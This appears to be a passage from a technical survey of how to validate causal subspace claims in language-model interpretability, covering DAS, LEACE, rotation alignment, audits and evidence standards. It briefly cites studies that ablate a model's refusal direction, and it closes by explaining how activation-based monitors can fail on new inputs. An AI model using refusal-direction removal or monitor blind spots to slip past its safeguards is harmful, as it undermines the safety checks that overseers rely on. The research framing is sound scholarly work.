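Suppose a two-dimensional activation holds a position signal p along v = (1, 0) and a name signal q along n = (0.6, 0.8), so that x = pv + qn. The base has p = 1 and q = 1, so its activation is (1.6, 0.8). The table shows the results of replacing the base's component along v with the component from each of three sources. The name signal stays at 1 each time, and the position signal should take its value from the source.

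| Source | Source activation | After the swap | Position signal after the swap | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = −1, q = 1 | (−0.4, 0.8) | (−0.4, 0.8) | −1 | −1 |
| p = −1, q = −1 | (−1.6, −0.8) | (−1.6, 0.8) | −2.2 | −1 |
| p = 1, q = −1 | (0.4, −0.8) | (0.4, 0.8) | −0.2 | 1 |

In the last row, the base and source have the same position, yet the swap changes the position signal. It has copied part of the difference in names. To avoid this, we can measure the position with a different vector, w = (1, −0.75), which gives 1 for v and 0 for n. The corrected swap is

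x + (wᵀa − wᵀx)v,

where a is the source activation. It gives the correct position in all three cases. It still writes only along v, but the remainder it keeps lies along n instead of perpendicular to v. LEACE, which measures a concept along one direction and subtracts it along another, has the same form. Standard DAS considers only perpendicular swaps, and in this example no single direction would make a perpendicular swap work for every source.

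The choice of remainder doesn't matter when the base and source differ only inside the subspace, as in the first row. The safest input pairs are therefore those that differ only in the variable under study.

We can also describe the corrected swap as a perpendicular swap in a different geometry. An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and some inner products make v and n perpendicular. Which one should we use? Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that a model's predictions don't settle the question. The probability of the next word y after a text x is proportional to

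exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)),

where λ(x) is the model's final vector for the text and γ(y) is the output vector for the word. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The probabilities stay the same, but A can change the angle between two concepts to almost anything.

Park and colleagues propose choosing the geometry based on what the concepts mean. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product makes the directions of all such pairs perpendicular. Under the paper's assumptions, the direction that measures a concept is then also the direction that changes it without affecting separable concepts. In ordinary geometry these directions can differ, as w and v do above. The researchers estimate the inner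 product from the output vectors of the whole vocabulary, assuming that separable concepts are uncorrelated across randomly chosen words. They report supporting experiments on LLaMA-2.

Finding that concepts are perpendicular under this inner product is weak evidence that the inner product is right. A reply, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reports that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Yao and colleagues summarise two explanations from Golechha and others: directions in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway, and rescaling the space to remove correlations can produce the pattern by itself.

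The argument from predictions also doesn't directly apply to the residual stream. Park and colleagues transform vectors after the last normalisation. Earlier in the model, RMSNorm computes each vector's ordinary length, so a matrix that stretches some directions more than others would change the outputs. The architecture therefore singles out ordinary angles in the stream. But RMSNorm uses that geometry only to compute one number per vector, which gives us no reason to expect the position and name signals to be perpendicular.

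We have to justify the rest by experiment. For the position signal in GPT-2 small, we could use some source prompts with the same names as the base prompt and others with different names, then measure how the swap changes the attention of the name mover heads. If the effect depended on the names, the swap would probably be copying something besides position.

### Aligning separately trained models

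Because of the residual stream's symmetry, a rotated copy of a model works as well as the original. This symmetry doesn't imply that two training runs produce rotated copies of each other, but *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, claims that they nearly do.

McCann compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70M, which has a 512-dimensional stream, and several copies of a two-layer model trained on matching brackets. McCann ran two copies on the same text, found the orthogonal matrix R that brings their activations closest together, and tested whether a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy could reconstruct the other's activations. Explained variance is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for reconstruction no better than guessing the mean, and negative for anything worse.

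| Measurement in Pythia-70M | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of a feature's activity in the two copies | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Share of features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

The ranges cover different layers. The large improvement in explained variance is good evidence that the copies' activations have similar shapes in different coordinates. But explained variance depends mostly on the directions with the most variance, so aligning a few of them can raise it substantially. The individual features match much less well, and in most layers these matches are weak evidence that the two copies have the same features.

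McCann also reports that R looks like a rotation drawn uniformly at random. The distance between R and the identity matrix averages 31.99, against an expected √(2 × 512) = 32. But the square of this distance is 2 × 512 minus twice the sum of R's diagonal entries, so the match shows only that this sum is close to zero. A matrix that shifts every coordinate along by one place has a distance of exactly 32. Its eigenvalues are evenly spread around the unit circle, so it would also pass the paper's other test for randomness. McCann rules out simple reorderings of the coordinates, but not other structured rotations. In directions where the activations barely correspond, R may also look random because it was fitted to noise.

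Another result is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before alignment, the output directions of the two copies' autoencoder features had an average best-match cosine of 0.91–0.93. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine of about 0.16. The autoencoders may have started from the same random values and moved little during training, in which case the high cosines would not be evidence about the models.

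According to the abstract, the rotation transfers steering vectors, but the steering experiments apply them without rotating them. The rotation also doesn't make the weights match. In the bracket model, the largest average squared difference in any weight matrix was at least 0.26 after alignment, compared with a target of 0.001. Predictions from one copy correlated at only 0.52–0.69 with the measured effects of ablating another copy's components.

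The exact symmetry requires one rotation for the whole model, because each layer adds its output to the same stream, but McCann fits a separate rotation at each layer. Oskin's results suggest that one rotation isn't enough to map one model onto another. When Oskin aligned two models by their output vectors, their concept directions in the middle layers were about 90° apart, no closer than unrelated directions. If one model were a rotated copy of the other, aligning the output vectors would have aligned the concept directions too.

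Matching coordinates one to one works even less well across separately trained models. Sweeney found that signed permutations fitted between such models failed on new data, and that only 0.5–3.1% of coordinates had stable partners. Models fine-tuned from the same base kept 96–100% of their coordinates in place. We can therefore try a subspace found in a base model directly on its fine-tuned versions, but a separately trained model needs a new search or a fitted map.

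A direct test for the position signal would fit a single rotation between the activations of two separately trained models on ordinary text, use it to map the position direction from the first model into the second, and swap activation components between inputs along the mapped direction. Comparing the result with swaps along random directions and along a direction fitted in the second model would show how much of the effect the rotation preserves. If the mapped direction worked, the rotation would preserve the signal's causal role as well as the similarity between activations. If only the newly fitted direction worked, both models would have a position signal, but the single rotation would not map one to the other.

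## Which criteria published work applies

Researchers rarely apply all five criteria to the same subspace. The closest thing to a count of which criteria they do apply is an audit of a related question, whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims.

### An audit of stated assumptions

A result supports a causal claim only under certain conditions, which statisticians call identification assumptions. For example, a successful swap supports a claim about one pathway only if the swap didn't work through another, dormant one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that papers often present a score, such as IIA, as establishing a causal claim without stating these assumptions.

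They chose ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction, patching and probing. One coder assessed each paper on four questions:

| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract give a basis for its causal claim? | None did. Two made explicit causal claims without one, and eight only implied a causal claim |
| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | None had a section for them, six discussed some, and four stated none |
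| Does the paper test whether its claim could be false? | None did so fully, three did so partly, and seven did not |
| Does a score take the place of the assumptions? | Yes in five, partly in three, and no in two |

Only two papers distinguished scores from assumptions: one by Makelov and colleagues, and a study of the reliability of probing. Both are about how such methods fail.

Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders. The coders recorded no paper with a section on identification assumptions, and recorded a score in place of the assumptions in 19 or 26 papers, depending on how disagreements were settled. But they saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. An abstract can't show whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so a count of zero was almost guaranteed. Lin and Liu present this zero as their most robust finding, but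 only the ten-paper audit looked at main texts.

The coders also disagreed often. They agreed on the disclosure of assumptions for 57% of the papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu say that neither sample can show how common these practices are in the field.

Some of the codes in the smaller audit seem too harsh. The audit codes the indirect object identification study as "no" on whether it tested if its claim could be false, but Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it was not. The Alpaca study also gets a "no", although Wu and colleagues ran their search on an untrained model as a control. The audit is fairly good evidence that these ten papers don't list their assumptions in one place, but not that they leave those assumptions untested.

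### Eight claims and what their authors tested

The next table compares eight influential or recent claims about subspaces. The sample is not random and probably overrepresents studies that examine their own methods closely.

A swap counts as tested if the researchers replaced the subspace's value with one from another input, and as partly tested if they only added a direction. Removal counts as tested if they ablated the subspace, and as partly tested if they disturbed it in some other way. "Automatic" means the claim concerns a single direction, so no smaller subspace exists. The last column shows whether the researchers looked for other subspaces that could play the same role, and random controls do not count as looking.

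| Claim and source | Swap | Removal | Smallest dimension | Stability | Weights against activations | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits in Alpaca: Wu and colleagues | Tested | Not tested | Partly | Partly | Not tested | Not tested |
| Position direction in GPT-2 small: Makelov and colleagues | Tested | Not tested | Automatic | Partly | Tested | Partly |
| Inhibition channel in GPT-2 small: Merullo and colleagues | Tested | Tested | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
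| Refusal direction: Arditi and colleagues | Partly | Tested | Automatic | Partly | Not tested | Not tested |
| Refusal cones: Wollschläger and colleagues | Partly | Tested | Partly | Partly | Not tested | Tested |
| Task subspace in Llama-3-8B: Tang and colleagues | Tested | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not tested | Not tested |
| Copying plane: Wang | Not tested | Tested | Not tested | Partly | Tested | Partly |
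| Subspaces ordered around the prediction: Guda | Not tested | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

These codes describe the main experiments and do not indicate whether the subspace passed. Several of the "partly" codes are debatable. For example, Merullo and colleagues found their channel in the weights and confirmed its effect by intervening, but did not compare it with a subspace found independently from activations.

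Only *Talking Heads*, which studies the inhibition channel, tests both swaps and removals. The choice of test seems to depend on the researchers' goal. DAS learns a subspace by training for successful swaps, so studies that use it report swaps. Researchers studying refusal want to control behaviour, so they report the effects of adding and ablating directions.

No study in the table is marked "tested" for stability. Most checked that an effect carried over to new prompts, or varied the amount of data, but none compared subspaces fitted to different kinds of prompts with repeated fits to the same kind. The studies also address minimal dimension only indirectly. For example, neither Wu and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues reported how well a series of smaller subspaces performed.

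Half of the studies don't compare weights with activations. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights to remove the refusal direction, but that edit is another way of ablating the direction and doesn't show which components normally write or read it.

### Subspaces ordered around the prediction

The last row of the table concerns a different kind of claim. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, splits the stream into four perpendicular parts:

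1. P is the activation's component along the output vector of the token that the model is about to predict.
2. D contains the directions along which the rest of the activation varies most across a set of prompts.
3. S contains the next most variable directions.
4. F is everything else, which is about 99% of the stream's dimensions or more.

Guda measures the effective dimension of each part by its participation ratio,

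PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2. If their variances are 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2.

In ten instruction-tuned models, D had an average effective dimension of about 4 on short questions and 13.6 on open-ended story prompts. This dimension did not grow with the width of the stream, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192. Guda takes this as evidence that models make predictions through a narrow interface that stays the same size as they grow.

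The dimension may reflect the prompts more than the models, because every model received the same prompts. In a post about the work, Guda reports that rewording the questions barely changed the dimension, while including more distinct items raised it substantially. Guda also acknowledges that a measurement across many prompts can't show what happens when a model processes a single prompt.

Guda also found that the prediction direction lies about 84–87° from the directions of greatest variance. This doesn't support Guda's suggestion that models keep predictions separate from the rest of their computation, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are typically about 89° apart.

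To test what the parts do, Guda rotated the activation's coefficients within one part at every step while the models continued a story. The first token to differ from the original continuation came, on average, at these positions, counting from zero:

| Part rotated | First changed token |
|---|---|
| D | 1.17 |
| S | 5.63 |
| The most variable directions in F | 6.52 |
| A random 12-dimensional subspace | 22.86 |

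Rotating D also changed the kind of response in 42.3% of outputs, for example by making the model comment on the story instead of continuing it. Rotating S changed the kind of response in 8.8% of outputs, and rotating the random subspace did so in 1.5%.

These large effects may come from the size of the edit. A rotation preserves the length of a component, so it moves a long component further than a short one. D contains the most variable directions by construction, while a random 12-dimensional subspace contains only a small part of most activations. Guda acknowledges that the random control is not clean. A better control would rotate ordinary principal components of matching size, chosen without reference to the prediction. This would show whether the results depend on the prediction or only on variance.

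Guda calls these four parts "measurement bins" and does not claim that the model itself divides its stream into them. The interventions support this description. Rotating the most variable part of F had nearly the same effect as rotating S, so the boundary between S and F doesn't mark a change in function. The boundary between D and S is also partly a matter of choice. Guda limited D to 12 dimensions for the interventions, but D's measured dimension on the story prompts, averaged over depth, was above 12 in six of the ten models.

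The criteria still apply to claims about what the bins do, such as the claim that D affects the next token sooner than S does. They don't require each bin to be a variable in the model's computation, because nobody claims it is one.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic also describe a small, distinctive part of the residual stream, sometimes called the J-space, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). According to Guda, they found it in the middle layers with a Jacobian-based lens. Unlike the logit lens, this lens accounts for how representations change between layers.

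If a method selects directions by their influence on the output, we should expect those directions to affect the output, so a more informative test would be to predict which change each intervention causes. We also need evidence from ordinary activations, because the method could select a dormant direction. Guda says that Gurnee and colleagues used statistics from a large set of prompts, which could help to provide that evidence.

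### What a stricter control can change

Even a criterion marked "tested" can provide little evidence if the control is weak. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of claims about how models explain themselves, applies an explicit evidence standard to a "cue direction" in three language models. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the direction had a substantial effect, which survived a comparison with control directions matched to the covariance of the activations. By the standards of most studies in the table, this would count as evidence of necessity.

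But a direction fitted to randomly shuffled labels reproduced most of the cue direction's effect, and the cue direction failed the paper's specificity criterion in all three models. Some of the control edits were larger than the edits along the cue direction, which might explain part of the negative result, but the edits in Llama's shuffled-label control were of comparable size.

### Criteria for an ideal concept subspace

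Several groups have proposed standards that researchers could use instead of choosing tests case by case. The closest to the five criteria is *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* by Guerner and colleagues (2023), which defines an ideal subspace for a concept such as grammatical number. The subspace should hold all the information about the concept and nothing else, and its orthogonal complement should hold everything else and nothing about the concept. Guerner and colleagues measure this information using the language model's distribution over the next word, so they don't need a separate probe.

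This standard is stricter than a successful swap, because it also asks whether a copy of the concept remains outside the subspace and whether the subspace contains anything unrelated. However, it can be impossible to meet when a model's variables are not perpendicular. In the earlier example, the activation was x = pv + qn, with a position signal p along v = (1, 0) and a name signal q along n = (0.6, 0.8). Consider two candidate directions for position:

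| Candidate direction | Component in the subspace | Component in the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | p + 0.6q | 0.8q |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8p | 0.6p + q |

The first candidate includes information about the name, and the second leaves information about the position in the remainder. No other direction satisfies both requirements. Yet a later component could read the position exactly from the second direction, so a failure on this standard may mean that the variables overlap geometrically rather than that the model lacks a position signal.

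Like a swap, the standard can't favour one set of axes inside the subspace. Nor does it ask which earlier components wrote the information.

### Axioms and a benchmark

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets out axioms for whole explanations. The axioms draw on abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs by approximating what each step does. They require an explanation to approximate the network's computation compositionally, so it must match the internal components as well as the final output. The researchers applied the axioms to a well-known study and to a transformer they trained on 2-SAT, a logic problem in which each constraint involves two variables.

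For a subspace, this would mean checking that earlier layers set its value as the explanation predicts and that later layers use it as predicted. Checking the earlier layers addresses a weakness of swap tests, which can succeed even when those layers don't set the value as predicted. But an explanation that satisfies the axioms may not be the only adequate one, because two explanations could both approximate the network well.

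The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on shared tasks. In its causal-variable track, a method must find the features of a hidden vector that correspond to a variable in a given algorithm. The benchmark scores those features by a form of IIA. DAS did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons.

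Shared tasks make methods much easier to compare than separate studies with different prompts and baselines do. But DAS is trained to raise this kind of score, so its success mainly shows that it finds effective swaps. A method could score well without finding a necessary subspace, the smallest one, or one that matches the weights.

Other proposals focus on circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns three ideals into statistical tests: a circuit should preserve the behaviour, account for where it happens, and contain no unnecessary parts. Of the six published circuits tested, those built into a model by hand met the ideals, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. The hand-built circuits provide a check on the tests, because a test that rejected a known mechanism would be too strict. No comparable set of hand-built subspaces has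 become standard, although the planted pathways of Liu and Chen provide a similar check for false successes.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist that a language model can apply to a written explanation. The checklist covers evidence of sufficiency, necessity and sparsity, along with held-out data, baselines and stability across random seeds. In a demonstration on a toy explanation of indirect object identification, the tool found strong causal evidence but no analysis of stability across seeds. Such a tool can quickly identify missing tests, but it can't determine from the text alone whether a reported test was a good one.

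### Tiers of evidence

The most detailed checklist is Mechanistic Validity, the website whose specificity tests were discussed earlier. It has about 27 criteria but no named author, and some of its reference values are the project's own estimates, so it is best treated as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sorts claims into five tiers. Each tier includes the requirements of the ones before it:

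| Tier | Main additional requirements |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise claim that could be false, and a measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the mechanism does more damage than removing a random control of the same size |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism works with the rest ablated, the effect is specific, and the result replicates |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result extends to new prompts or model sizes |
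| Validated | The account is complete within a stated scope and has made a successful new prediction |

Outside this sequence of tiers, a claim is "underdetermined" if the evidence fits several explanations equally well, and "disconfirmed" if the evidence contradicts it. The weakest type of evidence for a claim limits the claim's tier, so a very high IIA can't compensate for unreliable measurements.

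Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* places most published findings in the "causally suggestive" tier, but gives no count. Whether a claim about a subspace reaches that tier depends on which page of the site we follow. *Verdicts* requires evidence of necessity before a claim can leave the "proposed" tier. The Alpaca result would stay there, despite its high IIA and its comparison with random rotations, because Wu and colleagues did not test removing the subspace. *How to Write a Verdict Statement*, however, assigns "causally suggestive" to any IIA above baseline, even without an ablation.

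That page's own example is even more lenient. A DAS subspace for subject–verb agreement in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, with an IIA of 0.48, is judged "causally suggestive (pending baselines)", although nobody had run an ablation or compared the score with random vectors or an untrained model. "Proposed" would be a safer verdict, because a search can often find an effective swap in a layer that the task doesn't use.

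The criteria were written for heads and MLP layers, and some need changing before they apply to subspaces. To test minimality, Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* recommends removing each component in turn and checking that performance drops. A subspace has no fixed list of components, so the result depends on the axes we choose. Suppose a later component reads x₁ + x₂, and the proposed subspace is the whole x₁–x₂ plane. Removing either coordinate changes the sum, so the plane appears minimal. If we instead use the axes (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), removing the second changes nothing, so one dimension is enough. The test should therefore compare smaller subspaces in any orientation.

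The measure of agreement between methods has a similar problem. It divides the number of components that both methods found by the number that either found. This works for lists of heads, but two subspaces can overlap to any degree without sharing any basis vectors. Principal angles, with an estimate of the overlap expected by chance, would be a better measure.

The site counts DAS and the singular value decomposition as independent methods because DAS learns from behaviour and the decomposition uses only the weights. This is mostly reasonable, although training itself produces some overlap between them. When two such methods return almost entirely different components, the site recommends the verdict "underdetermined", whatever tier the claim would otherwise reach. In one such case reported from the site's own work, a circuit for subject–verb agreement found from weights shared almost no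 components with one found by a gradient-based approximation to patching.

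## Where the criteria conflict

All five criteria can give clear results for a subspace and still leave us unsure what to conclude. Sometimes the criteria don't distinguish between candidates, and sometimes different candidates score best on different criteria. Both problems occur in the three-unit network used earlier to illustrate dormant directions, where every score can be calculated exactly.

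### Four directions that pass the same tests

For an input t, the network's hidden layer is ta, where a = (1, 0, 1), and its output is the dot product of the hidden layer with b = (0, 2, 1). Since a·b = 1, the output equals t. If we patch along a unit vector v from a source input s, the output becomes

t + (s − t)(v·a)(v·b).

The swap works fully, giving s, exactly when (v·a)(v·b) = 1. Zero ablation along v leaves an output of t[1 − (v·a)(v·b)], which is zero under the same condition. In the isolation test, keeping only the component along v gives t(v·a)(v·b), which equals t under that condition too.

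The table lists four directions that satisfy it and, for each, the hidden layer after patching an input of 5 into an input of 1. The output is 5 in every row.

| Direction | v·a | v·b | Patched hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit: (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 5) |
| "Illusory": (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | (3, 2, 1) |
| Write: (1, 0, 1)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | (5, 0, 5) |
| Read: (0, 2, 1)/√5 | 0.45 | 2.24 | (1, 1.6, 1.8) |

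The third unit and the "illusory" direction are orthogonal, and the write and read directions have a cosine of 0.32. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that when there is one write direction and one read direction and the effects are linear, as here, both directions always match the effect of swapping the whole activation. Infinitely many other directions also match this effect, because any direction (x, y, z) does so when (x − y)² = z(x + 2y). One example is (8, 4, 1)/9.

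No paper that discusses this network scores the directions on all five criteria, so the following verdicts are newly calculated from its weights.

| Criterion | Third unit | "Illusory" | Write | Read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap and removal | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Smallest dimension | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Works on every input | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Share of squared length along the write direction | 50% | 25% | 100% | 10% |
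| Share of squared length along the read direction | 20% | 40% | 10% | 100% |
| Unique | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Agreement between weights and activations is the only criterion that distinguishes the four directions, but it doesn't determine which is best. For every direction that passes the swap test, the share along what the network writes multiplied by the share along what it reads is 10%, so a direction closer to what the network writes is further from what it reads.

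Stability also depends on the method used to find the direction. All four directions work on every input, but a search that rewards only correct swaps could return a different one each time. A difference in means would always return the write direction, and the gradient of the output the read direction.

Patching two directions together gives more information than patching each separately. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, to a linear approximation, the effects of an activation's orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole activation. Patching the third unit and the "illusory" direction together therefore moves the output from 1 to 9 instead of 5, because the remaining direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, normally cancels the effect of one of them. If an OR gate read two redundant copies instead, changing both would have the same effect as changing one.

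### Redundancy

When a model has redundant copies of a variable, as in the OR example, one copy can be sufficient without being necessary. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, found in a preliminary check that ablating one sparse autoencoder feature rarely changed the behaviour tied to it. Other features may carry the same information, and the model may recover it from another token. The study therefore steered along features instead, which can show what a feature is able to do but not whether the model relies on it.

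Removing a direction can also eliminate only part of the behaviour that adding it produces. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that adding a direction to an 80-layer model produced a behaviour it calls derailing. The researchers fitted the direction on half of 100 items, removed it at every layer while testing on the other half, and then swapped the halves. This reduced the number of items that derailed from 44 to 14, while removing a random direction reduced it only to 42.

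The model may have another way to produce the behaviour in the 14 remaining cases, but imprecise fitting could explain some of them. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82. If they were equally noisy estimates of one true direction, with independent errors, each would have a cosine similarity of about 0.91 with that direction, and removing either would leave about 18% of the signal. Removing both directions together on new items would help show how much the imprecision mattered.

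### Small subspaces and complete erasure

The smallest subspace that transmits a variable can be much smaller than the one an erasure method removes. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), researchers used a method close to iterative null-space projection to erase information about which way an object was moving, and had to remove many tens of directions before probes fell to chance. Steering along one of these directions left an average error of more than 80° in the decoded motion, where guessing gives 90°. Steering along all of them at layer 8 reduced the error to less than 0.5°.

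This is good evidence that the information is spread widely, but it doesn't show how few dimensions would have to be removed to erase it. A linear probe for an angle predicts two numbers, its cosine and its sine. By the same reasoning as in LEACE, removing the two directions along which the activations covary with those numbers would prevent any linear probe at that layer from predicting them better than a constant. So the conflict comes partly from deleting the directions that probes happen to use instead of these two.

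Some of the conflict remains even with a better method, because removing every copy of a variable takes more dimensions and is likely to damage other information. Lin and Liu credit Canby and colleagues with formalising this problem for probing as a tradeoff between completeness (removing all of a concept) and selectivity (leaving everything else alone).

### One subspace for every kind of prompt

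In the earlier example, a model writes a variable along one axis for questions and another for statements. If later components read only the axis in use, instead of the sum of the two, minimality and stability conflict. Patching the plane works for both kinds of prompt, but one of its two dimensions goes unused on any given prompt. Patching one axis works for only one kind, and patching along the diagonal between them has half the intended effect on each. We can claim one stable plane or two minimal directions, but no single direction is both minimal and stable.

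Refusal may be an example of this. In the refusal study by Wang and colleagues, one direction was enough for harmful requests, but the subspaces built from those requests did not fully cover refusals caused by an instruction to decline everything.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports a similar result for risk-taking, using steering directions derived from several families of data, including task instructions and the model's own choices. The pair of families compared explained 60% of the variation in the cosines between directions, while layer depth explained 4.5% and the choice of model 0.6%. Removing the span of the other families from a direction preserved 92% of its effect on behaviour. Several separable directions could therefore steer the same behaviour, although they may still act through the same later components.

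Two narrow claims seem preferable to one broad claim when we can predict, before running a swap, which direction a new prompt will use.

### Strong effects and side effects

An intervention can have a strong effect without being specific, and swapping the whole activation is an extreme case. RAVEL, a benchmark that includes facts about cities, has tests in which a method must change one attribute and leave the others alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that swapping the whole activation is expected to fail these tests because it changes the other attributes too. Deleting Wang's induction plane in GPT-2 small had a milder version of this problem. It removed most of the induction gain but also made the model worse on ordinary text.

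Making two directions orthogonal doesn't guarantee that their effects will be separate. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), steering towards one behaviour also produced a second, untargeted behaviour. The researchers removed the second behaviour's direction from the steering vector at each layer, but the vector could still induce both.

One possible reason appears in the three-unit network, where adding one unit of (0, 1, 0) raises the output by 2 even though that vector is orthogonal to the write direction. Directions computed from activations show where a model writes a variable, but the effect of steering depends on what later components read. To avoid a side effect, the steering vector would have to be orthogonal to the relevant read directions, which may be hard to find.

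### Ranking the criteria

If one criterion matters most, we can use it to settle conflicts. Wu and colleagues come close to this view in their reply to Makelov and colleagues, where they treat interchange intervention accuracy as the main measure of whether an algorithm describes a network. They say that an algorithm scoring 100% is a faithful explanation under the interventions performed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, calls faithfulness to the model's computation non-negotiable and treats legibility and coverage as further requirements.

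Joshi and colleagues rank evidence by their three levels of causal question and argue that evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher level. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as going beyond what the method had shown.

The best argument for ranking the criteria is that some bear more directly on the question than others. A claim about what a model computes with is causal, so a failed swap should usually count for more than a low cosine similarity. A ranking also gives an answer when the tests disagree.

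But ranking the criteria helps only if the top one distinguishes the candidates, and all four directions in the three-unit network do equally well on swaps. Wu and colleagues can accept this, because they think a network may have several correct descriptions. On that view, someone who says the network stores its input along the third unit is choosing arbitrarily among infinitely many correct descriptions.

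Giving priority to swap results also favours methods that optimise for them. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that swapping along a learned direction at the word "cherished" in a film review produced 86% of the full effect at layer 10, while swapping the whole activation there produced about 10%. They recommend reporting the ratio of the two effects to show how far a score exceeds what the model itself produces at that site.

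### Requiring every criterion

Makelov and colleagues set a stricter standard, that a patch should work if and only if the subspace faithfully represents the concept. For the position signal, they looked for evidence beyond the effect on the final answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, says researchers must determine whether a component is both necessary and sufficient. Tiered standards such as Mechanistic Validity's apply the same idea by degrees.

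This approach is attractive because the tests fail for different reasons, so a single mistake is unlikely to explain why a subspace passes all of them.

The main objection to requiring all five criteria is that doing so rejects real mechanisms. A redundant copy fails the removal test even if the model uses it on every input. In the three-unit network, no direction passes all five criteria, so we would have to conclude that the network has no mechanism for copying a number, even though its hidden layer plainly carries the input.

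Researchers can also satisfy a checklist without agreeing on what its terms mean. The review defines sufficiency as the isolation test does, with only the component active, but recommends testing for sufficiency with a patch, which leaves everything else active.

Lin and Liu propose a weaker rule that avoids some of these problems. Researchers who make a causal claim would state its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. A claim about a redundant subspace could meet this standard, as long as the researchers did not say the subspace was necessary.

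### Letting the purpose decide

The criteria also matter to different degrees for different uses. Joshi and colleagues argue that how precisely a method must identify a representation depends on what the representation is used for. A binary classifier works equally well with any invertible linear transformation of the right representation. Steering may need only the right subspace, while editing specific pieces of knowledge requires the individual axes within it.

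The table applies the idea to four uses of a subspace. Its last column gives the best choice in the three-unit network, assuming that noise is equal in every direction and that we want to steer with the smallest possible vector.

| Purpose | What matters most | What may fail | Choice in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | A reliable effect on new prompts, with few side effects | Uniqueness, necessity | The read direction, where one unit changes the output by 2.24 |
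| Monitoring | Accurate readings on new inputs | Swaps, removal | The write direction, where one unit of input gives a signal of 1.41 |
| Explanation | Swaps, removal under a stated ablation, links to the parts that write and read | Small dimension, if the variable needs more | The write and read directions together |
| Comparing models | Results that survive a change of coordinates and recur across training runs | Agreement between coordinate numbers | The product a·b |

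To explain the network, we can measure the difference between two inputs along b and write it along a. This turns the hidden layer for input 1 into exactly the hidden layer for input 5, and uses each direction as the network does.

The choice of coordinates needs the most care when we compare models. If the hidden units are h₁, h₂ and h₃, we can replace them with h₁ − h₃, h₂ and 2h₂ + h₃ and read the output from the last one. The network computes the same function, but now only one direction passes the swap test. The number of rival directions therefore depends on the coordinates, even when the function is fixed. We have much less freedom to change coordinates in the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, where the available changes are rotations, which preserve angles.

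The best case for letting the purpose decide which criterion matters is that it explains many of the disagreements without dismissing any result. A direction can be very useful for steering a model even if it explains the model's mechanism poorly, so a failed removal test need not matter to someone who only wants to steer. Joshi and colleagues describe a related position held by Nanda and others, who judge interpretability methods by their success on proxy tasks chosen to serve an ultimate goal.

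Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy is informative only if whatever it depends on also holds in other settings. They point to model edits that revert when a prompt is paraphrased, and to probes that fail on unfamiliar data. The objection is strongest for monitoring. A monitor may read an unused copy of a variable, and on unfamiliar inputs that copy may no longer match the one that drives the model's behaviour. Measuring accuracy on familiar inputs would not detect the mismatch, so a monitor meant for new conditions needs some of the causal tests that had seemed optional for monitoring.
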